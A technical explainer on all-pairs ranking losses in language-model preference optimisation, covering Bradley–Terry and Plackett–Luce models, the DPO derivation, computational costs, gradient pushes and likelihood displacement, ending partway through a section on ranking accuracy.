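# Pairwise ranking losses over all response pairs in preference optimisation

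## Background: from ranked responses to scores

A pairwise ranking loss is a training objective that compares items two at a time and penalises a model for scoring them in the wrong order. In preference optimisation, developers adjust a language model towards outputs that people or automated judges favour, and the items are responses to a prompt, often more than two. A ranked list orders K responses to the same prompt from best to worst, possibly with ties. Without ties, it contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, or six pairs for four responses and 28 for eight. The all-pairs loss averages a penalty over all of these pairs.

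The model being trained gives each response a score, written s. The gap of a pair is the score of the higher-ranked response minus the score of the lower-ranked one, so it is positive when the model orders the pair correctly. The penalty falls as the gap grows, and it usually takes one of two forms. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−gap)), shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The hinge loss, max(0, margin − gap), is zero once the gap reaches a fixed target called the margin.

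### Where ranked lists come from

One reason to rank several responses together is to save labellers time, since they read the prompt only once. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked people to grade text with an absolute number, but they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute grades. The team therefore asked labellers to pick the best of four responses. OpenAI's later InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), asked them to rank four to nine. Such judgements are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four on sentiment and summarisation tasks, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

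A model can also do the ranking. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) sampled eight responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter language model, had an 11-billion-parameter model compare each response with the others, and labelled each response with its average probability of winning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and formed all six pairs from each set.

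In mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong, a program can check it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward models trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same problem. Answers that are both correct or both incorrect are tied, so eight answers of which three are correct yield 15 usable pairs instead of 28. If all eight are correct, there are no usable pairs. *Language Ranker* (2025) handled this problem by sampling 100 responses per instruction, drawing smaller groups at random, and discarding any group that did not contain both a positive and a negative response.

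### From scores to probabilities

The most direct way to get scores is to train a reward model, which gives each response a single number for its quality. Lambert explains that developers usually build one by attaching a small linear layer to a language model. The language model processes the prompt and response together, and the layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into the score.

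The Bradley–Terry model gives that number a meaning. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the probability of one response beating another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength is exp(s), the score can be any real number, and the assumption becomes

P(A beats B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = σ(s_A − s_B),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A difference of 1 gives the stronger response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Put another way, the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds, and such differences add up along a chain. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, the model leaves no freedom about A and C: A must win with probability 0.69.

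Only the differences between responses' scores affect the probabilities, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The InstructGPT team used this freedom to shift their reward model's output so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of draws without replacement. The best response comes first, with probability proportional to its strength, then the best of the rest, and so on until none remains. For scores s₁, s₂, …, s_K listed in ranked order,

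P(ranking) = ∏ₖ exp(sₖ) / (exp(sₖ) + exp(sₖ₊₁) + … + exp(s_K)), with k running from 1 to K.

With two responses, the second factor is 1 and the first is the Bradley–Terry probability. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick only the best response, so they fitted their reward model using only the first factor.

Plackett–Luce also implies Bradley–Terry for each pair inside a longer ranking, which three responses are enough to show. Let A, B and C have strengths a, b and c. Of the six possible orders, three place A above B:

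| Order | Probability | With a = 4, b = 2, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | a/(a+b+c) · b/(b+c) | 8/21 |
| A, C, B | a/(a+b+c) · c/(b+c) | 4/21 |
| C, A, B | c/(a+b+c) · a/(a+b) | 2/21 |

The first two rows add up to a/(a+b+c), the probability that A comes first. Adding the third gives

a/(a+b+c) · (1 + c/(a+b)) = a/(a+b).

The strength of C cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry probability for A against B. In the numerical column, the total is 14/21 = 2/3 = 4/(4+2). A shorter argument works for longer lists. If we keep drawing until either A or B comes up, the chance that it is A is a/(a+b), regardless of the earlier draws. Each pair taken alone therefore follows Bradley–Terry. However, the pairs from one ranking are not independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C.

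### Training a reward model, or the policy itself

The logistic loss follows from these probabilities. To fit a reward model, developers look for the parameters that make the observed preferences most likely. For a single comparison, this means minimising −log σ(gap), which equals log(1 + exp(−gap)). The loss is 0.69 when the gap is zero, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

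In the original procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model then supplies the training signal for a second stage. The policy is the language model in training, and the reference model is a frozen copy from before this stage. For each prompt, training searches for the policy π that maximises

(average reward of the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y that the policy produces. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β controls how strongly that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

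Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model and apply the comparison loss to the policy. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), rests on a short derivation. For a prompt x and a reward function r, define a new distribution over responses:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

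r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for the reward in the objective above turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_opt is the best policy for the reward r. The rearranged line then expresses the reward in terms of the best policy, but it includes Z(x), a sum over every response the model could write. Even estimating this sum takes a great deal of computation.

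In a gap the difficulty disappears. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log(π_opt(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π_opt(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)).

The DPO loss replaces π_opt with the policy being trained. Each response gets the score β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), known as the implicit reward, and the difference between two responses' scores goes into the logistic loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the method through the same steps. The constant also cancels for whole rankings, because it multiplies every numerator and denominator in the Plackett–Luce formula by the same factor. Responses to different prompts have different constants, which would not cancel, so all responses in a ranked list must share one prompt.

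Discarding the constant loses no generality. Reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy, so Rafailov and colleagues group them together. They prove that each group contains exactly one function with the form of an implicit reward, provided that the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

β determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to produce a given gap. With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, a gap of 1 requires the ratio between the two responses' probabilities to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, relative to the reference model. With β = 0.5, the value used there for summarisation, the factor is only 7.4. Even the larger factor can come from small changes per token, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a preferred response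 of 100 tokens supplied the whole change, each token would need to become about 10.5% more probable on average.

### The same losses in web search

Both penalties come from research on search engines. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims set out to learn from the links that people click. Clicks give information about how results compare with each other, but they are poor evidence that a page is good in absolute terms, because users rarely scan far down the results and may never see a better one. If someone reads from the top and clicks results 1, 3 and 7, they have skipped 2, 4, 5 and 6. This suggests that result 3 should rank above 2, and result 7 above 2, 4, 5 and 6.

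Joachims scored each document with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of words it shared with the query, and wanted the weights that put the fewest pairs in the wrong order. Finding these weights exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. He instead minimised an easier objective, which adds a penalty for each pair to a term that keeps the weights small. The penalty is max(0, 1 − gap), where gap is the preferred document's score minus the other's, so it is zero when the preferred document scores at least 1 higher. This is the hinge loss with a margin of 1. The method became known as RankSVM, after the support vector machine, a classifier trained in the same way.

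The logistic version followed three years later, when Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) introduced RankNet in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*. RankNet is a neural network that scores documents one at a time and learns from pairs. Their data from a commercial search engine covered 17,004 queries with up to 1,000 documents each, and they compared documents only within a query. They used σ to convert each score gap into a probability and penalised that probability's distance from a target. A target of 1 gives the logistic loss. For ties, they could set the target to one half, which minimises the penalty when the gap is zero and so draws the two scores together. They expected the loss to tolerate wrong labels better than a squared penalty, because for a badly misordered pair it grows only linearly with the gap.

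Liu and colleagues apply document ranking to language models by treating the prompt as the query, the responses as the documents, and the implicit reward as the relevance score. For lists of two responses, the RankNet loss is then the DPO loss, and the RankSVM loss matches a variant of SLiC, another method that trains the policy on preferences. The analogy is closest for reward models, which, like search engines, score existing candidates. A policy has to write its own response, so ordering the training responses correctly helps only to the extent that it changes what the policy writes.

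## The all-pairs loss and how it is computed

For one prompt with K ranked responses and no ties, the all-pairs loss is

L = 1/(K(K−1)/2) · Σ ℓ(s_i − s_j), summed over all pairs in which response i ranks above response j.

Here s_i − s_j is the gap, and the penalty ℓ is either the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−gap)), or the hinge loss, max(0, m − gap), where m is the margin. Training minimises the average of L over all prompts. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) write both versions this way in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, with a margin of 1. Liu and colleagues omit the division. When every list has the same length, as in their main experiments, this only rescales the loss.

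The formula uses the ranking only to determine which response in each pair comes first, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one unless developers weight the pairs differently.

With two responses the average has a single term. If the score is the implicit reward, the logistic version becomes

L = log(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))) = −log σ(β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))),

which is the ordinary DPO loss. Moving from pairs to ranked lists therefore adds terms to DPO but changes nothing inside them.

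### From four scores to one loss

Suppose labellers rank four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the model scores them 1.0, 1.2, 0.1 and −0.5. The model wrongly places B above A but orders the other five pairs correctly.

The computation first runs the model once on each response to get the four scores. It then subtracts every score from every other to form a matrix of differences. Each cell below is the row's score minus the column's.

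| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| C | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | −1.5 | −1.7 | −0.6 | 0 |

Only six of the 16 cells belong in the loss. The diagonal compares each response with itself, and every cell below it repeats one above it with the opposite sign. A mask, which is a grid of ones and zeros of the same size, keeps a cell only if the row's response ranks above the column's. For tied responses it removes both cells, since neither ranks above the other. Without the mask, the logistic loss would include both cells for each pair, and log(1 + exp(−gap)) + log(1 + exp(gap)) is smallest when the gap is zero, so training would pull all the scores together.

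The size of the matrix can be mistaken for the number of comparisons a method uses. Liu and colleagues describe training on "all 64 pairs" of eight responses, but 64 is the number of cells in the full matrix, and the mask keeps at most 28 of them.

The last steps are to apply the penalty to the remaining gaps and take the mean:

| Pair | Gap | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | −0.2 | 0.80 |
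| A above C | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| A above D | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| B above C | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| B above D | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| C above D | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Mean | | 0.37 |

For comparison, a model that gave all four responses the same score would have a loss of 0.69. The misordered pair has the largest loss, but the five correctly ordered pairs account for almost two thirds of the total, because the logistic loss never reaches zero. If the labellers had tied B and C, that pair's loss of 0.29 would be excluded and the mean over the other five pairs would be 0.39.

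The model in the example orders five of six pairs correctly but still gets the full ranking wrong. *Cheems* (2025), a project that built reward models and a benchmark for Chinese, measures accuracy on both pairs and full rankings. On prompts from real users, its reward model got 83% of pairs right but only 43% of full rankings.

### Forward passes and memory

Running the model on a response, known as a forward pass, takes by far the most computation, while the subtractions take almost none. A response's score normally depends only on the prompt and the response itself, so A's score of 1.0 can be reused in all three of A's pairs. A list of K responses therefore needs K forward passes.

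If developers instead store each pair as a separate training example and shuffle them all, each of a prompt's K responses appears in K−1 places in the dataset. The model changes with every update, so a response's earlier score is out of date and the model has to process the response again. Each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs contains two responses, so training takes K(K−1) passes instead of K. For four responses that is 12 passes instead of four, and for nine responses it is 72 instead of nine. Lambert describes keeping all of a prompt's pairs in one batch as the usual practice, partly because shuffled pairs made reward models overfit.

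The count is the same when the model being trained is a policy. A single forward pass over a finished response gives the probability of every token, so scoring does not involve generating text. The implicit reward also requires the reference model's probabilities. Since the reference model never changes, developers can run it once on each response before training and store the results.

The grouped computation saves time but uses more memory. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, uses the intermediate results of the forward pass and can't begin until all K scores are available. The graphics processor (GPU) has to hold the intermediate results for all K responses until then. Their size grows with the number of tokens, so a list of eight responses takes about four times as much of this memory as a pair of responses of similar length.

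GPU memory soon becomes the limit when responses are long. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on up to six responses per prompt. They processed at most one prompt at a time on each 80-gigabyte GPU and truncated the texts to 192 tokens. They accumulated gradients from eight GPUs over eight steps, so that each update used 64 prompts. They list the extra GPU use per prompt as a limitation of the method.

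*Cheems* instead leaves some pairs out. It has more than five responses per prompt on average, and puts all of a prompt's responses in one batch if they fit. Any excess goes into later batches. The model still processes each response only once, but the loss omits every pair whose responses are in different batches. If six responses are split into four and two, the loss includes only seven of the 15 pairs.

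Extra computation can also reduce memory use while keeping every pair. The model first scores all K responses without storing intermediate results, and the gaps between scores determine the derivative of the loss with respect to each score. It then processes the responses again, one at a time, and multiplies the gradient of each score by that derivative. The products sum to the same gradient as before. This method needs only enough memory for one response at a time, but it adds K forward passes.

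Separate passes also make the model process the prompt K times. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and eight responses of 500 tokens each, it processes 20,000 tokens, 14,000 of them repeats of the prompt. Putting the prompt and all eight responses in one row reduces this to 6,000. Meta did this to train the reward model for Llama 3, with two or three responses per row in random order. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the method as an approximation to separate rows, and reports that it made training more efficient without a loss in accuracy. It is an approximation because language models of this kind process text from left to right, so a later response's score can depend on the responses before it unless developers block this. Shuffling at least keeps the model from learning to associate a certain position with a good response.

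*You Only Judge Once* (2026) also scores all of a prompt's responses in one forward pass, using a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and video, with up to 24,576 tokens per row. The computation required stayed nearly constant as the number of responses grew, whereas it rose in proportion when responses were scored one at a time. Long prompts probably explain much of this result, because another response adds little computation when an image or video fills most of the row. With short prompts and long responses, a single pass avoids less repeated work, and longer rows require extra computation because the model has to relate each token to all the tokens before it.

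### Dividing by the number of pairs

Four responses form six pairs, and nine responses form 36. In a plain sum over pairs, a prompt with nine responses would therefore weigh six times as much as a prompt with four. Dividing each prompt's sum by its number of pairs gives both prompts the same weight. One reason for the division, according to Lambert, is that prompts with many responses would otherwise dominate the loss.

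Averaging over pairs gives each prompt equal weight, which is a rough choice because a longer list carries more information. Summing over pairs exaggerates the difference, since it gives a list of nine responses six times the weight of a list of four. The gaps between neighbouring scores determine all the others. In the example, A − B is −0.2 and B − C is 1.1, so A − C must be 0.9. Only K−1 gaps among K scores can therefore vary freely, which makes eight for nine responses and three for four. By this count, the longer list carries about 2.7 times as much information about the scores.

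The code has to average the loss within each prompt first, and then across prompts. If a batch contains one list of nine responses and one of four, taking a single mean over all 42 pairs brings the imbalance back, because 36 of the pairs come from the longer list.

When some answers are tied, the summed loss can be divided by the number of untied pairs or by the number of all pairs. If three of eight answers are correct, dividing by the 15 untied pairs gives the prompt full weight, while dividing by all 28 pairs gives it about half. If only one answer is correct, there are seven untied pairs, and dividing by 28 gives the prompt a quarter of the full weight. The formulas of Zhao and colleagues sum over untied pairs but divide by K(K−1)/2, the number of all pairs, so prompts with many ties count for less. Developers who divide by the number of untied pairs have to skip lists that have none,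 to avoid dividing by zero.

### What to use as the score

The formula works with any score a model can assign to a response, but the choice of score affects what training has to change and how response length influences the loss.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) read a reward model's score only at the token that marks the end of the response. They found that the model's outputs at earlier positions were nearly always negative. Those outputs are not valid scores, because the loss was never applied to them. Cutting a long response to save memory can therefore remove the only position with a valid score.

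The all-pairs loss does not determine the overall level of the scores, so *Cheems* adds the average squared score to the loss. This term pulls the scores towards zero and also discourages very large gaps between responses, which the output layer can easily produce.

A reward model can learn to favour longer responses even though length does not appear in the formula for its score. If labellers or automated judges mostly prefer the longer response, the model can reduce its loss by rewarding length. *Cheems* tested a correction on pairs labelled by GPT-4o, discarding some so that the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. This raised the reward model's result on the project's benchmark, which averages accuracy on pairs and on whole lists, from 0.549 to 0.571.

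For a policy, length enters through the arithmetic. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, and each token's contribution is zero or negative, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. Suppose that one response has 50 tokens and another has 200. In both, the average log-probability per token was −1.00 under the reference model and has risen to −0.98 under the policy. The possible scores are then:

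| Score | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −49 | −196 | −147 |
| Average log-probability per token | −0.98 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Implicit reward with β = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A response's total log-probability is a poor score because it depends mostly on length. Yuan and colleagues solve this by dividing it by the number of tokens. They use no reference model, so the score measures how probable a response is under the current model, rather than how much training has changed that probability. The ranking before training can therefore be poor. On a set of human comparisons, the average log-probability under LLaMA and Alpaca before preference training favoured the preferred response in only about 45% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. After training, Alpaca's figure was 62%, compared with 68% for the reward model that had ranked the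 training responses.

An average log-probability also has a narrow range, since it cannot rise above zero. A response that averages −0.98 per token can gain at most 0.98. With the logistic loss, a gap of 0.5 between two responses still leaves a penalty of 0.47, compared with 0.69 for no gap. Developers who use average log-probabilities with this loss therefore usually need to multiply the score by a constant. Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem by using a hinge loss without a margin, which is zero for any positive gap.

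At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every response has an implicit reward of zero and every pair has the same loss, whatever the lengths. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes this initial effect of length, but length still affects how the reward changes later, because the reward is a sum over tokens. In the table, the same small rise in log-probability per token gives the longer response four times the reward. If the log-probability per token fell by the same amount for both responses, the longer one's reward would fall four times as much.

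Huang and colleagues compared DPO's implicit reward with a reward model's output by training both kinds of model on the same 92,858 comparisons of summaries, in the same order and with the same learning rate. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four random seeds. At every size, the implicit reward was less accurate on held-out comparisons. They suspect one cause is that a reward model can change its score a lot through its output layer, whereas DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to do the same. They also point out that DPO's loss acts on all tokens instead of only the last, and that it includes β, which they set to 0.05 without trying other values. An implicit reward can in principle express the same preferences as a reward model, so its lower accuracy more likely comes from difficulty in training than from a limit on what it can represent. The experiment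 covers a single task and small models, and it does not separate the suspected causes.

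## How the loss moves each response, and whether the order is learned

The derivative of the loss gives the direction and strength with which gradient descent changes each score. For a single pair, the derivative of log(1 + exp(−gap)) with respect to the gap is −σ(−gap). The loss therefore pushes the higher-ranked response's score up and the lower-ranked response's score down, each with strength σ(−gap). The strength is 0.5 when the gap is zero, and it approaches 1 for a badly misordered pair and 0 for a pair with a large positive gap.

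### The net push on one response

In a ranked list without ties, each response belongs to K−1 pairs. Its net push adds up the pairs it should win and subtracts the pairs it should lose:

push on i = Σ σ(−(s_i − s_j)) over all j ranked below i − Σ σ(−(s_k − s_i)) over all k ranked above i.

The averaged loss also divides every push by the number of pairs, which the numbers below leave out. In the earlier example, the ranking was A, B, C, D and the scores were 1.0, 1.2, 0.1 and −0.5. Each row shows the pushes on one response (the totals come from unrounded values):

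| | From A | From B | From C | From D | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | +0.55 | +0.29 | +0.18 | +1.02 |
| B | −0.55 | | +0.25 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| C | −0.29 | −0.25 | | +0.35 | −0.18 |
| D | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.35 | | −0.69 |

The loss pushes B down even though B ranks second. B scores higher than A, and the downward push from that pair outweighs the upward pushes from B's pairs with C and D. The loss can push B down even when all four responses are already in the right order. If A, B, C and D score 1.0, 0.9, −2 and −3, B's net push is −0.40, because B is already far above C and D but only 0.1 below A.

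Each pair pushes one score up and another down by the same amount, so the pushes in a list always sum to zero.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that every pair has a weight of σ(0) = 1/2 at the start of DPO, when all implicit rewards are zero. The net push on a response is then half the difference between its wins and its losses. For four responses, ordered from best to worst, the pushes are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. *COPR* (2023) derives the same pattern and concludes that, early in training, scores rise in equal steps from the worst response to the best. The push on each response in the first update therefore depends only on how many others it beats, which is also the count used for its Borda score.

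The initial push on a response also depends on the length of the list. When the loss is divided by the number of pairs, the best of K responses gets an initial push of 1/K, which is 1/2 for a pair and 1/9 for a list of nine. In that list, the fifth response gets no initial push.

Tied responses do not push each other up or down. If three of eight answers are correct, each correct answer starts with a total push of +2.5 and each incorrect one with −1.5. If only one is correct, it starts with +3.5 and the others with −0.5 each. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also exclude comparisons between tied answers to mathematics and programming problems, although their loss combines the remaining comparisons differently. They add a verified solution as an extra top response because few sampled answers are correct early in training.

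*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) derives the gradient of a loss that compares only the best response with all the others. The winner gets the only upward push, and the others share a downward push of the same total size, divided in proportion to their strengths, exp(s). On the example scores this gives +0.65 for A, −0.43 for B, −0.14 for C and −0.08 for D. B can never receive an upward push under this loss, but under the all-pairs loss it does once A's score leads B's by about 0.4, if the other scores stay the same.

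There is some evidence against giving misordered pairs the largest pushes. *FocalPO* (2025) modifies DPO to put less weight on pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly, and its Llama 3 and Mistral models did best in nearly all cases on two chat benchmarks. This may be because many of the pairs that a model persistently misorders have wrong labels, but benchmark results cannot establish the reason.

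The net push also gives the gradient for the model's parameters. When the score is the implicit reward, its gradient is β times the gradient of log π(y), so the update direction is the sum over the list of

β · push on i · ∇log π(y_i),

divided by the number of pairs. This is ordinary training on the K responses with a weight on each, except that some weights are negative. It also explains why the K separate backward passes of the memory-saving method described earlier reproduce the full gradient exactly.

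### From pushes to probabilities

A positive push means the loss would fall if this response's score rose and the others stayed fixed, but the response can still become less probable.

The loss constrains only the gaps between responses' scores. To open a gap of 1 at β = 0.1, training could raise the preferred response's log-probability by 5 and lower the other's by 5, or lower the preferred response's by 20 and the other's by 30. Both give the same loss. Every response in a list can lose probability at once, because that probability can move to responses outside the list. The absolute level of the scores does not matter for a reward model, which generates no text, but it can change what a policy writes.

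Responses also share parameters, so an update aimed at one changes the others. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the effect for pairs. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, these log-probabilities change by approximately

Δ log π(preferred) ≈ C · (‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩),

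Δ log π(rejected) ≈ C · (⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²).

C is a positive number that includes the learning rate, β and the pair's weight. The inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is large when the gradients are long and point in similar directions. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C · ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so to this approximation the gap cannot shrink. The individual changes depend on the inner product:

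| Inner product | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with the rejected gradient longer | Falls | Falls further |
| Between them, with the preferred gradient longer | Rises further | Rises |

For example, if the squared gradient lengths are 4 (preferred) and 9 (rejected) and the inner product is 5, the changes are −C and −4C, so both fall. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. They found that the rejected gradient was often longer, which makes a joint fall more likely. A joint rise is also a problem if the rejected response is unsafe, because the model becomes more likely to write it.

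The calculation extends to longer lists. A small step changes log π(y_i) in proportion to Σⱼ (push on j) · ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩. A component that all K gradients share equally cancels, since the pushes sum to zero. If it is larger in some gradients than in others, it does not cancel. Suppose that at the start of DPO the gradients of A, B and C share a component of length 1, that this component has length 2 for D, and that each response also has a separate component of squared length 0.5. In arbitrary units, the changes are:

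| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net push | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Effect of the shared component | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Effect of the separate component | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Change in log-probability | −0.75 | −1.25 | −1.75 | −3.75 |

All four responses become less probable, including the two with positive pushes, and yet every gap grows.

### Likelihood displacement

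Likelihood displacement, which is common in DPO, is a fall in the probability of preferred responses during training meant to favour them. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on it and describes it as a tendency for the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses to go to zero.

Pal and colleagues studied the effect in 2024. According to Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, Pal's team observed it on datasets where the two responses in a pair differed by only small edits. The team's method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model.

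Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested why similar responses cause trouble. They trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements, using pairs that differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". The preferred response gained probability when it was that single word, lost probability when "sentiment" followed, and lost more when "sentiment based on my judgement" followed. In their analysis of a simplified model, the differing word likewise gains probability while the identical words after it lose some, because the two responses use those words in nearly the same context and the gradients there almost coincide. With Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B trained on pairs of summaries, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses, whereas losses with an added imitation term raised the preferred response's log-probability.

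Shared endings are not the only cause. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and responses of one token each. They first trained three models to produce the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts and recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training. Depending on the model and the pair of tokens, the average fall was between 0.21 and 0.96:

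| Model | Trained to prefer | Preferred token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No |

A shift from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer, unlike a harmless shift from "Yes" to "yes". Razin and colleagues explain such reversals by how a language model computes token probabilities. The model has a vector for every token, and a token's probability grows with the inner product of this vector and the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

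Suppose the vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes", where the first coordinate represents disagreement and the second emphasis. "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1), because the disagreement cancels. Moving the state by (0, −1) changes the inner product by 0 for "No", −1 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes", so "Yes" rises relative to the other two.

These results seem to contradict those of Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, who proved that a preferred response of one token gains probability. Their proof assumes that only the final layer is trained and the internal state stays fixed, which excludes the mechanism that Razin and colleagues describe. It also assumes that several tokens start equally probable, whereas most of the preferred tokens in the table started with a probability close to 1 and had little room to rise.

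For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the internal states across each response's tokens to get H⁺ for the preferred response and H⁻ for the rejected one, then compute ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖². A higher value predicts a greater contribution to displacement. The expression is the condition for gradient entanglement with internal states in place of gradients.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs in which the preferred response refused an unsafe request. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity values prevented this more effectively than adding an imitation term.

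Later work has extended these explanations without settling on one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared updates on a single pair with updates that combine many pairs, measuring the effects on 64 prompts. After one step on a single pair, the preferred response and others similar in meaning gained probability, the rejected response lost some, and unrelated responses barely changed. With many pairs, these side effects interfered with one another, which could lower a preferred response's probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that no existing explanation covers all losses of this type, and attributes displacement to the implicit reward not being normalised.

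Displacement probably does the most harm when few responses are acceptable. If a model becomes less likely to produce a correct solution, that solution is hard to replace, whereas a summary usually has many good alternatives. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several earlier papers found worse performance in mathematics and reasoning after DPO.

All of these experiments used pairs. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested longer lists by training Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. The loss was the list likelihood, and the score was the average log-probability per token, without a reference model.

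On 600 new lists, the trained model scored the best response highest 99.5% of the time and ordered more than 94% of pairs correctly. But almost every text it generated repeated the fragment "textt". The log-probability of the preferred responses had fallen by about 11 nats (natural-log units) per token, making each token roughly 60,000 times less probable. The same training caused 14 of 17 base models to collapse in a similar way, usually onto a single token.

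Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the model's final internal state that was nearly the same for all prompts and responses. In four collapsing runs, they added this shift to the original model and recomputed the scores. Preferred and rejected responses both lost 15 to 65 nats per token. The average gap between them changed by only 0.2 to 2.7, so a loss that depends on gaps does little to prevent such a shift.

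How far training pushes the model depends on the scale of the score. By the paper's calculation, the list loss keeps pushing until the gap reaches about 42 nats per token. For DPO with β = 0.1, the gap is only about 0.3 nats per token, because the implicit reward sums changes over the whole response. DPO did not collapse even with three times the usual training.

The all-pairs loss also depends only on gaps, so with the same score and a similarly small β it would permit the same shift. Li and colleagues tested a different loss, so it is an open question whether the all-pairs loss would collapse as readily.

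### Whether training produces the intended order

A policy trained with DPO orders responses in two ways, by implicit reward and by probability. The loss acts on the implicit reward, which measures how much more probable a response has become since training began, but text generation depends on the probability itself. A response can therefore become much more probable during training and still be less probable than one that started with a much higher probability.

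Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, ranked responses by the probability the model gives them. Their ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response is at least as probable as the other. If a prompt has more than two responses, the whole order has to be correct. Random guessing orders four responses correctly one time in 24, but a pair one time in two, so ranking accuracy on four responses is not comparable with accuracy on pairs.

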